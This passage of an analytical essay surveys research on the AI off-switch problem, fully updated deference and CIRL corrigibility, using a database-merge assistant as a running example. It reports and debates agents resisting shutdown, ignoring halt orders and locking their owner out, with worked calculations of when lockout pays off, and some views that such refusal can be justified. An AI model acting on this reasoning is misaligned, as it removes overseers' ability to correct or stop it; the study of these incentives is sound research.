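In these versions the robot learns about the person's utility only from the switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let it learn beforehand. The person first reports preferences between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these to estimate a utility function, then adopts a new option, keeps the existing one, or defers to the person. A robot with no uncertainty left never defers to a person who errs, and if communication has any cost, it doesn't defer to a rational person either.

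Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom gave 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, but robots that kept a range of possible functions sometimes did. After 30 comparisons, a robot that tracked its remaining uncertainty therefore still had reason to defer in some cases.

The simulations count every decision not to defer as disabling the switch, and the original game also has no move in which the robot acts while the switch still works. A real assistant could start the merge without asking and leave the halt button alone. This would often lose less value than waiting, so a confident assistant may remain stoppable more often than the games suggest.

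### From one decision to many

*The Off-Switch Game* leaves sequences of decisions to future work, and Benavoli and colleagues do the same for repeated play. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) covers many steps, but its agent defers because the designer specifies reward functions that make it corrigible, not because of what it expects to learn. The argument below is an inference from the one-step theorem and from how a sophisticated-inference agent plans.

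Suppose the assistant will handle *T* separate jobs for an owner who never errs. If it locks the owner out, it does so permanently, and it then has no other way to learn what the owner wants. With the owner's access in place, job *t* is worth 𝔼[max(*U*ₜ, 0)]. With the owner locked out, it is worth only max{𝔼[*U*ₜ], 0}, with both averages taken over the assistant's present beliefs. The difference is the one-step incentive for that job, Δₜ. If leaving the access in place has a one-off cost *c*, such as the time it takes to set up a log that the owner can read, the total advantage of doing so is

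$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t \;-\; c$$

Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure about each job, the stakes are again 10 either way, and *c* is 1. Each job adds 0.5 to the value of leaving the owner's access alone. An assistant that considers only the next job calculates that value as 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it locks the owner out. One that plans over ten jobs gets 5 − 1 = 4 and leaves the access alone.

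A sophisticated agent could calculate this sum by tree search, because the branches it imagines include the owner's later halts and what the agent would believe and do after each one. Where the scheme is Bellman optimal, the agent would make the choice that follows from the sum. But it would have to keep the relevant branches, and the usual pruning would remove every branch that represents a 5 per cent chance of an unwanted job.

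Looking further ahead doesn't help if the owner's access slows down every job. If each slowdown loses 1, ten jobs give 5 − 10 = −5, and the longer plan strengthens the case for locking the owner out. The one-step results have the same weakness. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the original game hold only if getting the person's feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. It also matters that the lockout is permanent, since an assistant that could lock the owner out for one job and let them back in for the next would have to weigh only that job.

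The assumption that the assistant cannot learn any other way is also strong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent with a settled goal, but accepts that it can benefit an agent that is uncertain of its goal and treats the person's interventions as good evidence about it. Like *The Off-Switch Game*, it adds that an agent with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable the switch and use those sources instead.

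### Active inference agents that model other agents

To foresee a halt, the assistant needs a model of the owner as someone who observes, believes and acts. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, added it to sophisticated inference. Their agent keeps its own beliefs apart from its estimate of the other agent's beliefs, so it can represent the other as mistaken. Its search then alternates between the two:

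1. It works out which actions the other agent is likely to take, given that agent's beliefs and goals.
2. For each of these, it updates its own picture of the world and considers its own possible actions.
3. It imagines what it would observe and revises its beliefs.
4. It imagines what the other would observe and revises its estimate of the other's beliefs.
5. It repeats this up to the planning horizon, then passes the scores back up the tree, weighted by how likely each of the other's actions is.

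In one test, two agents had to swap corners on a 3 × 3 grid, and they would get stuck permanently if they met. Without theory of mind, both took the short route through the centre and collided. When one had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went round. In a second test, both agents knew of the same apple. Without theory of mind, both went for it and only one could eat. With it, one agent searched elsewhere and both ate. These were illustrative runs, and Pitliya and colleagues leave statistical comparisons over many runs to future work.

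An assistant with this kind of search could foresee that if it started the merge, the owner might notice and press halt. But the agents in the tests already knew each other's goals, so they had none of the uncertainty that produces deference in the off-switch game. Each also scored its plans by its own preferences. An assistant that worked this way could foresee the owner's halt and act to prevent it.

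Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated predicting a partner from caring about the partner's payoff. Their agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent gave its partner's payoff a weight between 0 and 1. Pairs that learned to predict each other but had a weight of 0 never cooperated with each other. When agents with the same ability to predict had a weight of 0.6, both cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. This experiment supports the condition that the assistant's preferences must refer to what the owner wants.

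The same experiments also varied planning depth. Against a partner that copied its last move, an agent with a weight of 0.3 cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it planned one step ahead and 95 per cent when it planned two, because it could foresee that its partner would cooperate in return. When the partner was another agent with the same weight, whose later moves depended little on the first agent's current move, planning three steps ahead instead of one reduced mutual cooperation from 20 to 14 per cent. Albarracin and colleagues conclude that deeper planning magnifies whatever the agent's model predicts about its partner. That fits the sum over many jobs, where looking further ahead strengthens or weakens deference depending on what the assistant expects from the owner each time. However, their planner compares fixed sequences of moves, so it does not do the closed-loop planning that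 sophisticated inference uses.

Nobody appears to have tested an active inference agent with an off switch or a person who can halt it. The nearest experiment is probably the one in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (Paterson, Stein and colleagues, 2026). A simulated arm has to touch two of four objects at once, and only a simulated user knows which two. In each cycle, one part of the system previews the movement for which the user's reaction would reveal the most about their goal. The user signals satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the system updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and an active inference controller then moves the arm.

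The arm succeeded in 73.4 per cent of 576 attempts, compared with 97.9 per cent when the controller was given the goal from the start. Yet at the end of an attempt, the system's top estimate of the user's goal was correct only 17 to 47 per cent of the time, depending on the number of joints. Touching the wrong objects carried no penalty, so the arm could succeed even when the system had not identified the user's goal. The user's signals corrected the system's beliefs but could not stop the arm. The simulated user also behaved exactly as the system's model assumed, which real people won't do.

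### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters, but an assistant that has read every record in both databases knows things the owner doesn't. Garber and colleagues gave the person and the AI separate private observations and kept all other conditions favourable to deference, with a shared payoff, a rational person and free feedback.

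In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This works better because only the AI can see whether the code is legacy code, which does little harm at worst, and because the person can infer that the code is modern when the AI waits. So an AI that shares the person's goals can have a reason to bypass them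 even if they are perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues also proved that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the person knows, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to what it knows. Between these extremes, better information for the person doesn't reliably lead to more deference. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always waited when the person saw only the first digit of the version number. When the person saw the full number, the AI ran one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 1.33. The result held even when the person took no account of what the AI's decision to wait revealed.

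Communication between the AI and the person has similar effects. If the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to them, but if the person can tell the AI everything they have observed, the AI never needs to defer. So an assistant that expected to question the owner and learn everything they knew about the merge would also expect not to need the owner's decision afterward.

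## The view that the agent will learn quickly and then act alone

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain loses its reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*, which is also the title of his original account on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He also argues that an agent that expects to finish learning may resist shutdown while it is still learning.

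### Yudkowsky's example

An AI thinks that one of three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ or *U*₃, is the right one, and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome does well under all three. The AI also believes that people know which function is right, in the sense that whatever they did without the AI would turn out fairly well under it.

The AI begins to favour *U*₁ and acts on it, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It concludes that *U*₁ was wrong, which leaves *U*₂ and *U*₃ with a probability of one half each. Yudkowsky gives it five options:

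- Continue with *U*₁.
- Switch to *U*₂.
- Switch to *U*₃.
- Pursue the average of *U*₂ and *U*₃.
- Shut down and let people pursue what they want.

The AI prefers shutting down to pursuing the average when

$$\tfrac12\,U_2(u_\Delta) + \tfrac12\,U_3(u_\Delta) \;<\; \tfrac12\,U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12\,U_3(v_3)$$

Here *u*_Δ is the outcome the AI would reach by pursuing the average, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the outcomes people would reach if *U*₂ or *U*₃ were right. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI would achieve 10 by pursuing the right function, 0 by pursuing the wrong one and 5 by compromising, while people would achieve 6. Guessing and compromising are then both worth 5 to the AI, so it shuts down. It thinks people are less capable than it is, but they know what to aim for and it doesn't. With ten functions left instead of two, a guess would be worth only 1, and the case for shutting down would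 be much stronger.

The argument fails if the AI can mix its possible goals without much loss. Yudkowsky imagines that *U*₂ counts paperclips and *U*₃ counts staples. A universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples would probably score better on average than anything people would do.

He then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as it can about which function is right, and pursues that one. In the illustration, this option is worth 10 if the AI is sure to learn the answer, and it is better than shutting down as long as the AI has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right. People had an advantage only because they knew something the AI didn't, and the AI can learn it by watching them.

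One possible repair is to make the AI believe that it can't learn which function is right. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to shut down. The AI defers because it thinks people would act differently depending on which function is right, which makes their behaviour evidence. If people would do the same thing either way, with acceptable results under both functions, the AI could probably find something that did even better under both. And if the right function had no connection with human behaviour, the AI would have no reason to defer to people. It would eventually run out of evidence and pursue the average of the remaining functions as if that average were a fixed goal.

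### What learning cannot correct

Someone has to specify how evidence about people should affect the agent's goal, and Yudkowsky calls this specification a meta-utility function. Let *T* be the goal the agent would have after applying this function to all the evidence it could reasonably collect, and let *V* be what people really want. Further learning brings the agent's goal closer to *T*. If the specification is wrong, *T* differs from *V*, and the agent will resist changes to the specification just as an agent with a fixed goal would resist changes to that goal.

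Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research group that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley.) The AI's best guess is blue. When people try to shut it down, they point out that they know their favourite colour and it does not. The AI asks, they say red, and it has no further use for them. The AI was uncertain and the answer changed its plan, but the only thing it could learn was the colour.

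The office assistant could have a milder version of this fault. Suppose its designer specified that the owner wants whatever leads to the fewest complaints. The assistant would learn to predict very well which merges lead to complaints. But if the owner is too busy to complain about most mistakes, the assistant will not discover that it is measuring the wrong thing, however much it studies.

A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, describes learning what people want as the easy step, since even a permanently misaligned agent would want to know this, if only to deceive them. The hard step is writing a procedure that reliably identifies people's wishes among everything the agent knows and makes them its goal. Any civilisation would use the same rules for Bayesian updating, but an alien race would write a different procedure for this step.

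Yudkowsky also considers an agent that believes its own final conclusions will be worse than people's judgement. But the agent would update on any evidence for this, and would then trust its conclusions again. He compares the belief such an agent would need to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. It isn't clear that any decision theory handles the puzzle in a way that would help here.

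As of 2017, Yudkowsky knew of no formal specification that would lead an agent to *V*. He argues that if designers had one, they could let the agent learn and would no longer need it to be corrigible.

### Losing the reason to defer before learning ends

The off-switch results support the claim that deference ends after learning, since a robot that is certain of the person's utility gains nothing by waiting. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey similarly argues that an agent that learns people's values has an incentive to follow a shutdown instruction if the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. A fully updated agent would already have any information the instruction could give it.

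The agent has to learn facts about the world as well as the person's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* that a robot could know a person's utility function exactly and still choose something the person knows to be disastrous. An assistant might know everything about the owner's wishes but not know that the payroll system still reads from one of the databases, so it would still have a reason to stop when told to.

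The claim that deference may end earlier needs more support. Yudkowsky argues that if people can predict that an AI would want to act without interference after seeing all the evidence, a sufficiently advanced AI can predict it too, and will behave as if it had already updated. The AI only has to predict that it will become confident of some goal, and that it will be able to pursue that goal, whichever it is, only if nobody has shut it down. This is consistent with Bayesian reasoning, which only rules out expecting a belief to move in a particular direction. For example, if the assistant expected to be more confident tomorrow that the owner wanted the merge, it should be more confident today.

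Even so, an agent that is still learning would not behave exactly like one that has finished. It has a reason to protect its ability to act later, but it would also keep listening to people in the meantime because what they tell it is still useful.

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave show how this can happen when the off-switch game lasts for many rounds. Suppose the robot has two possible actions and 100 rounds. It proposes one of them, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that the action is worse than shutting off. But shutting off would end the game, and the other action might be worth taking in the remaining 99 rounds. The robot therefore does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next. (In this version the person can tell the robot to shut off but cannot force it to.)

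The robot has disobeyed the shutdown command, but it has also dropped the action the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave say that the disobedient robots in their analysis typically pause or become more cautious, and are unlikely to carry out a rejected plan. They also propose letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut off". A person who dislikes one action but sees value in another will then choose "wait", so the robot can infer from an order to shut off that it has nothing worthwhile left to do. This assumes that the person picks the right answer, but it suggests that an assistant has less reason to resist an owner who can halt single jobs than an owner who can only delete it.

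In the original off-switch game, the switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide whether to act. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, this one applies even if the robot would end up with the right goal.

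### How a sophisticated planner could prepare

A sophisticated planner could estimate when its owner's corrections will stop being useful to it. The rat in the T-maze did not foresee that it would lose interest in its cue, because its search covered only the two moves of the current trial. An agent that searched many trials ahead could have predicted the change. Nobody appears to have simulated such an agent with an off switch, so what follows is an inference from the planning method and the off-switch results.

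Suppose the owner has a settled view on merges of this kind but makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, either halting a merge they want or allowing one they don't. A merge is worth 10 if the owner wants it and minus 10 if they don't, so the assistant should defer until it is more than 95 per cent sure that the owner wants it. The assistant starts out 60 per cent sure and reads the owner's messages, each of which indicates the owner's view correctly 80 per cent of the time.

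If the assistant reads two more messages in favour of merging than against, it will be 96 per cent sure that the owner wants merges. If it reads three more against than in favour, it will be 98 per cent sure that the owner doesn't. It can calculate in advance that it will reach one of these points after slightly fewer than four messages on average. It doesn't know which one, but it knows that it will then expect to be right more often than the owner.

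If the agent ends up 96 per cent sure that the owner wants merges, the owner's veto from then on lowers the expected value of each merge by 0.1, because wrongly blocked merges lose 0.48 on average and rightly blocked ones save only 0.38. If locking the owner out causes a one-off loss of 5, the agent recovers that loss after 50 merges.

The assistant could also lock the owner out at the start, while only 60 per cent sure. It would then lose the owner's veto, which would be worth 3.5 on any merge it had to decide at once, but it could avoid most of that loss by delaying the merge until it had read the messages. It would have a reason to lock the owner out early if the owner might delete it before it finished learning, or if a lockout would be harder later.

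The plan to learn and then act alone needs four things:

1. Learning that the assistant can complete. It doesn't have to become certain. In an exchange with Russell that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky says that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, or when the evidence costs more than it is worth.
2. An owner who is less reliable than the assistant's final belief. If the owner made the wrong decision only 1 per cent of the time, the assistant would still do better to defer after reading the same messages.
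3. A way to learn from the owner without being bound by the owner's decisions, such as reading messages or asking questions. If the assistant could learn only from halts that took effect, locking the owner out would end its learning.
4. A low cost of removing the owner's control, compared with what the assistant expects to gain over all its later jobs. The cost includes the effort, the risk that the owner notices, and the value of any corrections the assistant would still have needed.

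A one-step planner could not use the prospect of finishing its learning, or the chance to learn without being bound, because both help only through later actions. It might read the owner's messages for their epistemic value, but it would see no benefit in staying free to act on them. It could use the owner's unreliability and the small loss from a lockout, but only if it was already confident, could lock the owner out and merge in a single move, and would recover the loss on that one merge. In the example, the loss from the lockout would have to be less than 0.1.

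The planner might need to look a long way ahead. In the larger maze, the rat found its way round the barrier only once it planned as far ahead as what Friston and colleagues call a "critical horizon". A plan to lock the owner out might also appear suddenly as the planner looks further ahead, in which case tests of a shallow planner would reveal little about a deeper one. Searching a full tree over 50 merges would be impractical, but a planner that estimated the value of positions at the edge of its search could reach the same conclusion with a much smaller tree.

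Other details of the planner could keep it from finding this plan. If the designer stored the owner's wishes in the model's fixed parameters, basic sophisticated inference would not account for learning them when planning, but sophisticated learning would. Pruning can also leave the harm of the owner's halts out of the calculation, as well as their benefit. When the assistant is 99 per cent sure that the owner wants a merge, it gives a halt a probability of 5.9 per cent, just below the usual pruning threshold.

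### When removing the switch gains nothing

Defenders of assistance games, including Russell in the exchange with Yudkowsky, reply that a fully updated agent has no reason to remove the switch either. An agent that is certain what the person will decide is indifferent between acting directly and announcing its plan, because the result is the same. Freedman and Gleave likewise describe such a robot as ambivalent. If the assistant knows that the owner wants the merge, and the owner never errs, the merge is worth 10 whether or not the owner can halt it. Even a slight disadvantage to locking the owner out would then lead the assistant to leave the owner's access alone.

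Russell applies the same reasoning to the period before learning ends. In Yudkowsky's sixth option, the AI's first action is to do nothing and keep observing. Russell sees no problem with this if it is guaranteed to be harmless. But if it might do harm, perhaps because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI can't be certain that people would allow it to continue, so it has a reason to let them decide.

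This reply holds when the person never errs and the agent loses nothing by leaving the switch in place. Errors by the person break the tie, and so does the penalty for communicating that Benavoli and colleagues considered. Because removing the switch also carries a penalty, the agent can tolerate some error. For example, when locking the owner out carries a penalty of 5, an assistant that loses 0.1 on each merge through the owner's delays would still leave the owner's access alone if it expected fewer than 50 merges.

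The reply also requires the agent's final goal to agree with what the person would choose. The paperclip AI is not indifferent, because it knows that people will shut it down and it would then make no paperclips. Russell objects that an AI could be certain of such a goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. Yudkowsky answers that he expects the same failure from any specification anyone knows how to write.

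If he is right, the reply can fail even if the owner never errs, because the agent judges the owner's reliability by its own goal. The assistant that aims for the fewest complaints would foresee the owner halting merges that nobody would have complained about. It would count each halt as a mistake by the owner and as another reason to lock the owner out.

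## The view that deference may rightly end once the agent has learned

If an assistant has correctly learned what its owner wants, the owner is better off if it ignores a mistaken order. Some writers therefore accept much of Yudkowsky's description of a fully updated agent but don't find it alarming. They think permanent deference is too much to ask of an agent that reasons well, and that the real danger is an agent that learns the wrong thing.

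### When refusing to shut down is right

Defenders of utility uncertainty, which gives an agent a probability distribution over possible goals instead of one fixed goal, have replied to Yudkowsky's argument in online debates. They point out that in his example, what people really want is not among the AI's three candidate functions. The AI therefore gives it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The defenders treat this as a separate fault and ask what happens without it.

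Suppose that one of the three functions is right. The AI refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people would on their own. If that expectation is correct, shutting it down would harm them. In the earlier example, the AI achieves 10 by finding and pursuing the right function, while people achieve 6 without it, so a shutdown would leave them 4 worse off.

If the AI is wrong, its mistake is factual. It might think it has a 90 per cent chance of finding the right function, and so expect 9, when its real chance is 50 per cent and it will achieve 5 on average. A better reasoner would know the real chance and shut down. Defenders of this view therefore expect the problem to fade as AI systems become more capable and make fewer mistakes. They concede that developers may select systems for effective action more than for accurate beliefs, and that keeping beliefs accurate may reduce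 performance.

Critics answer that what counts as a mistake depends partly on how someone specified the agent's goal. The assistant that aims for the fewest complaints makes no error by its own standard, so greater intelligence would not reveal one. The defenders' argument works for errors in reasoning, but they set aside errors in the specification at the start.

### People as sources of data

There is a similar dispute in the comments on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum post expressing doubt that testing and patching can make AI systems reliably corrigible. One commenter argues that a good Bayesian agent will eventually work out people's values at least as well as they could by correcting it, and that once it knows this, it will treat what they tell it as data. The commenter thinks it unreasonable to want an agent that lets people change its mind forever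 and never concludes that they are confused or untruthful.

The commenter also denies that such an agent becomes impossible to correct. A Bayesian belief can come very close to certainty without reaching it, and enough opposing evidence will lower it again. The commenter estimates that this would take about 30 bits of evidence. Each bit doubles the odds, so 30 bits shift them by a factor of about a billion.

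In the merge example, an owner who makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time is 19 times as likely to halt an unwanted merge as a wanted one, so each halt provides about 4.2 bits of evidence that the owner doesn't want merges of this kind. Even if the assistant initially sees only a one-in-a-billion chance that the owner doesn't want them, seven halts would bring it to nearly even odds, provided the owner's errors are independent.

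The commenter expects a good reasoner to look for a new explanation when it sees evidence this surprising. Physicists had a lot of evidence for Newtonian mechanics, but it came from situations where relativity predicts almost the same results, so it did not count against relativity. Similarly, an assistant that has handled hundreds of small merges correctly may still be wrong about one that affects the payroll, and the owner could tell it so.

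The post's author replies that this behaviour is corrigible, but that the mechanism that produces it stops working after some number of updates. Corrigibility is supposed to last even if the designers made mistakes in the agent's goal.

The seven halts also change the assistant's belief only if its model links halts to unwanted merges. Suppose that, under its model, the owner halts merges out of nerves and will stop half of them whether they want them or not. Each halt then gives no information about whether the owner wants the merge, so even a thousand halts would leave the assistant's belief unchanged. A basic sophisticated inference agent cannot add the missing explanation, because it updates over a fixed set of hidden states. An agent that could revise the structure of its model, as Da Costa and colleagues propose, might do better.

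Some defenders answer that an agent which rules out important possibilities would be too bad at learning to be dangerous. But a designer can write the agent's assumptions about people's wishes separately from its methods for learning about everything else. An assistant could then be excellent at managing databases and still consider only two possible accounts of what its owner wants.

### Doing better than an obedient robot

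An agent can serve a person better by disobeying, even before it has finished learning. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over if the owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person orders an action in each round and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same reward,

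$$R(a) = \theta \cdot \phi(a)$$

where *φ(a)* lists the features of an action, such as its speed and price, and *θ* gives the weight the person places on each feature. Only the person knows *θ*, so the robot has to infer it from the orders. The person is noisily rational and chooses each order with a probability proportional to exp(*R*/*β*), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. In the main analysis each round is independent of the last, so the robot can't improve later rounds by experimenting.

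Their first theorem is that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The reward is linear in *θ*, so the action with the highest expected reward is the best one for the average *θ* given the orders so far. The person's order is among the actions the robot can choose, so the robot will follow it unless another action has a higher expected reward. If the person is perfectly rational, no other action ever does, so the best robot always obeys.

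When the rewards of two actions differ by 2, an owner with *β* = 2 orders the better one 73 per cent of the time. An assistant that had already learned *θ* would always choose the better one, and would earn 0.54 more per round on average than an assistant that obeyed.

Milli and colleagues simulated robots facing ten actions with ten features. As a robot learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were in fact the best choice. A robot that used its own judgement eventually benefited an unreliable person more than a reliable one, but the benefit came more slowly because the unreliable person's orders were poorer evidence.

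The robot in this model can ignore an order but can't stop the person from giving more. The result therefore supports an assistant that sometimes ignores its owner's instructions, but it doesn't show that the assistant would do well to remove the owner's access to the halt button.

The theorem also assumes that the robot's model is right. When Milli and colleagues left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model but still eventually reached the highest possible advantage. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

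A robot with the wrong features can disobey even the first order it receives. Suppose three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action the single best one, so a robot that always takes the best action for its estimated weights will never follow an order to take it. If the middle action is to do nothing, the person cannot get the robot to do nothing by ordering it.

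A robot that acts on the single most likely value of *θ* turns out to be safer in two respects. It is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that infers *θ*, and its choices stay the same if it misjudges how reliable the person is. (In the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, by contrast, robots with a single best estimate never deferred. Those robots had to decide whether to wait for the person's decision, while these already have the person's order.)

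Milli and colleagues used this early obedience to detect missing features. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders, then checked for each one whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. With the right features, it nearly always should, so a low rate suggests that features are missing, and the robot then keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

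### Why uncertainty is not a fallback

The case for letting deference end depends on the agent having a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many alignment researchers consider designing such a procedure the hard part, and hoped that corrigibility would protect people if designers got it wrong. The agent's uncertainty can't provide that protection, because it disappears even when the procedure settles on a wrong answer.

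One difficulty is that people make mistakes, and their behaviour alone may not reveal which choices were mistakes. Suppose the owner approves every merge proposed on a Friday afternoon. The owner may want those merges, or may approve anything to get home. If both explanations predict the same behaviour, another approval doesn't change the odds between them. An assistant whose designer set its initial odds at nine to one in favour of the first explanation will still have those odds after a thousand Fridays.

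Utility uncertainty could still be useful as a temporary measure if agents won't run out of evidence for a long time, or if cognitive scientists can improve models of human error as fast as AI advances.

### A sign error

A small programming error is enough to produce the failure that worries the critics. Carey's example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, in which a robot loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, starts with a choice between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on a parameter *θ*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the person knows. Its true value is 2 − 52*θ*. In 10 per cent of cases the robot's code has a plus sign in place of the minus:

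| | *θ* = 0 | *θ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about *θ*, so it loses 50 whenever *θ* is 1. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the risky action. The faulty robot ignores the order. It assumes that the person is almost always right about which action is best, and it calculates that carrying on is best for either value of *θ*. It can therefore only explain a shutdown order as a rare mistake, and it learns nothing from it. The theorems in *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?* do not apply because both require the robot to have correct beliefs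 about the person's reward.

If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can get a positive result. They order the safe action first, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the gain disappears if the robot can reach the same outcome by a route where the person can't order a shutdown. The faulty robot takes that route to avoid the shutdowns that people occasionally order by mistake.

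Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, a working robot shuts down too, and the person gets nothing. If the reward only matches what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, a small difference in incentives decides whether the faulty robot can be stopped. It can be stopped if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the button if doing so would leave it slightly better off, for instance because it can use the button's parts for something else.

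The check for missing features also has a gap. Carey imagines a person who always chooses the better of two actions and a robot whose model treats the two as the same action. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the check. Once it acts for itself, it takes the worse action every time, so it will never shut down if shutting down is the better action.

A robot can also fail in this way when it considers the right goal among others but has the wrong model of how the person behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two to build one of two shapes. For the shape the person wants, the only good next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, placing a block at the side or on top is equally good.

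The robot assumes that the person chooses moves as if building alone, with no thought of what the robot will learn from them. A side block is then twice as likely if the person wants the first shape as if they want the second. If the robot gives the first shape a probability *b* beforehand, its belief after seeing a side block rises to at most

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is below one third, the result is below one half. For example, a robot that starts at 30 per cent rises only to 46 per cent and then completes the wrong shape. It does the same if the person places a block on top instead. Nothing the person does can prevent this, and assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help.

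Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that in a class of such games, a robot that expects the person to choose moves partly to communicate can identify the goal in one step. The example has no off switch, but the person loses control of the outcome because of what the robot assumes about them.

In a comment below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave connects Carey's argument with fully updated deference. If an AI has learned a person's preferences perfectly, it may be acceptable for its deference to end. But if it is wrongly convinced that the person loves vanilla ice cream, the person can't correct this belief by asking for chocolate. The AI may decide that the person is biased against admitting to such a plain taste.

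### When nobody can check the model

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the people in charge may assume that the assistant's model is right when they can't check it. If the owner knew it was right, there would be little reason to object when the assistant overruled a mistaken order, and nobody would want the assistant to overrule anything if the owner knew the model was wrong.

In the earlier merge example, an assistant that is 96 per cent sure the owner wants merges expects to gain 0.1 per merge by removing the veto of an owner who errs 5 per cent of the time. If its model is wrong and the owner wants none of these merges, 5 per cent of them still go ahead with the veto in place, for an average loss of 0.5. Without the veto they all go ahead, and the average loss is 10. Removing the veto therefore does harm on average if the model has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being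 wrong in this way. Even if the assistant were completely certain that the owner wants the merges, the threshold would be only 5 per cent.

The assistant's calculation leaves out this chance because its 4 per cent of doubt covers only the possibilities in its model. An owner who doubts the model can therefore have good reason to keep the veto while the assistant, judging by its model, has good reason to remove it. Searching further ahead would not help the assistant, because it would use the same model to predict every branch.

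A designer could try to make the agent uncertain about its model of people. In the discussion below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman favours systems that can tolerate errors in that model, perhaps by maintaining several models, because removing every error seems impossible without fully simulating human minds. Carey objects that the agent would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning under that much uncertainty is intractable, so designers would have to rely on approximations, which can also contain errors.

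Another possibility is to let a system learn people's preferences, inspect what it has learned, and only then build those preferences into a more powerful agent. The confidence this would justify depends on what people can inspect. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares present methods to testing a cargo ship on a lake when it must later survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Training can remove each visible fault without removing its cause. The post calls for methods that let developers read an AI's beliefs and desires directly and, if the AI is best understood as Bayesian, identify its prior.

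Milli and colleagues recommend that designers make robots err on the side of obedience at first, but that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. Gleave doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable, and would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. An owner could test that calibration on routine merges, but would have much less evidence about the rare ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

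## The view that deference needs a basis other than uncertainty

If nobody can check the assistant's model of its owner, the owner's control should not end when the assistant stops finding corrections informative. The owner can keep control if the assistant learns early that the owner wants to, and treats that as a wish to satisfy. Alternatively, designers can build acceptance of correction into the assistant's goal, so that the assistant accepts correction whatever it learns.

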